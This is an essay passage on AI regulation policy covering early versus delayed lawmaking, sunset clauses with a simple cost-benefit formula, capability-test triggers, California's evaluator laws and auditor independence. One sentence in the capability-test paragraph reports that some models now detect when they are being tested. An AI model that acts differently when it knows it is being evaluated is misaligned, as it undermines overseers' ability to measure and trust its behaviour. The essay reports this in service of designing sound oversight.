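Supporters of early rules often argue that legislators who delay will eventually write worse ones in a panic. Some cases fit this pattern. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the government later relied on it to collect the phone records of most Americans. In 2014 a federal oversight board found no terrorism investigation whose outcome the phone records programme had clearly changed, and Congress ended the programme the next year. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut eight reactors within months and partly replaced them with coal, which kills far more people than nuclear power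 does because of its air pollution.

Other disasters led to good laws. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, a rule that still underlies drug regulation. Legislators had been debating a drug bill since 1933, so they did not have to write one from scratch during the crisis. Having a draft ready does not guarantee a good law, since parts of the Patriot Act also came from earlier proposals. But the drug bill's opponents had five years to find its faults in public. Even people who oppose an AI law for now have reason to want a full public debate about one.

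### Making rules easier to correct

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Suppose that there is a probability *p* that a rule turns out to be bad and would do harm *H* each year, and otherwise it brings a yearly benefit *B*. Let *c* be the chance that legislators would repeal a bad rule without a deadline, and *r* the chance that they would renew a good one before it expired. If bad rules always lapse, a sunset clause is worthwhile when

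*p*(1 − *c*)*H* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*B*.

With *p* at 40%, *c* at 10%, and *H* and *B* both at 5, the left side is 1.8. The right side is 3 × (1 − *r*), so the sunset clause helps only if legislators would renew a good rule more than 40% of the time. Congress may not be that reliable. In July 2023 it let a programme for securing dangerous chemical plants expire, and federal inspectors lost authority to enter them. Bad rules do not always lapse either. Congress made most of the Patriot Act's temporary surveillance powers permanent in 2006. Sunset clauses therefore suit heavy restrictions better than light reporting duties, because letting those duties lapse would do more damage than keeping them.

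If safety duties start when a model passes a capability test, nobody has to guess when a danger will arrive, but the rule depends on the test. Anthropic's models became too capable for most of its quick biology tests before the company could say whether they were dangerous, and some models now detect when they are being tested. A low compute threshold could decide which models developers must test, and the results could then decide which safeguards apply. The threshold would still become outdated, but if it was low enough, the usual mistake would be an unnecessary test.

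Legislators can also leave the details to a body that updates them. In July, *SB 813* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described a bill for a state commission that would publish minimum and advanced standards for judging AI systems and review them at least once a year. According to the California State Senate, the version that Newsom signed in September sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations under a state agency. CIO Dive reports that he signed a second law the same day that creates a register of AI auditors. These laws are a cheap way to build up a profession that hardly exists yet, but the developers who most need checking can decline to take part. Europe's experience also suggests that a duty that depends on delegated standards should not take effect until those standards exist.

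Licensed private evaluators have more expertise than most agencies, but also closer ties to the companies they judge. The FAA let Boeing's own employees approve much of the 737 MAX on its behalf, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. When auditors were instead assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and some of their readings were rechecked, they reported much more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

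Anthropic has suggested both random assignment and a shared fund for AI evaluators. Repeat checks would be harder to copy from pollution inspections, where a second inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again, because two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model's risk is acceptable.
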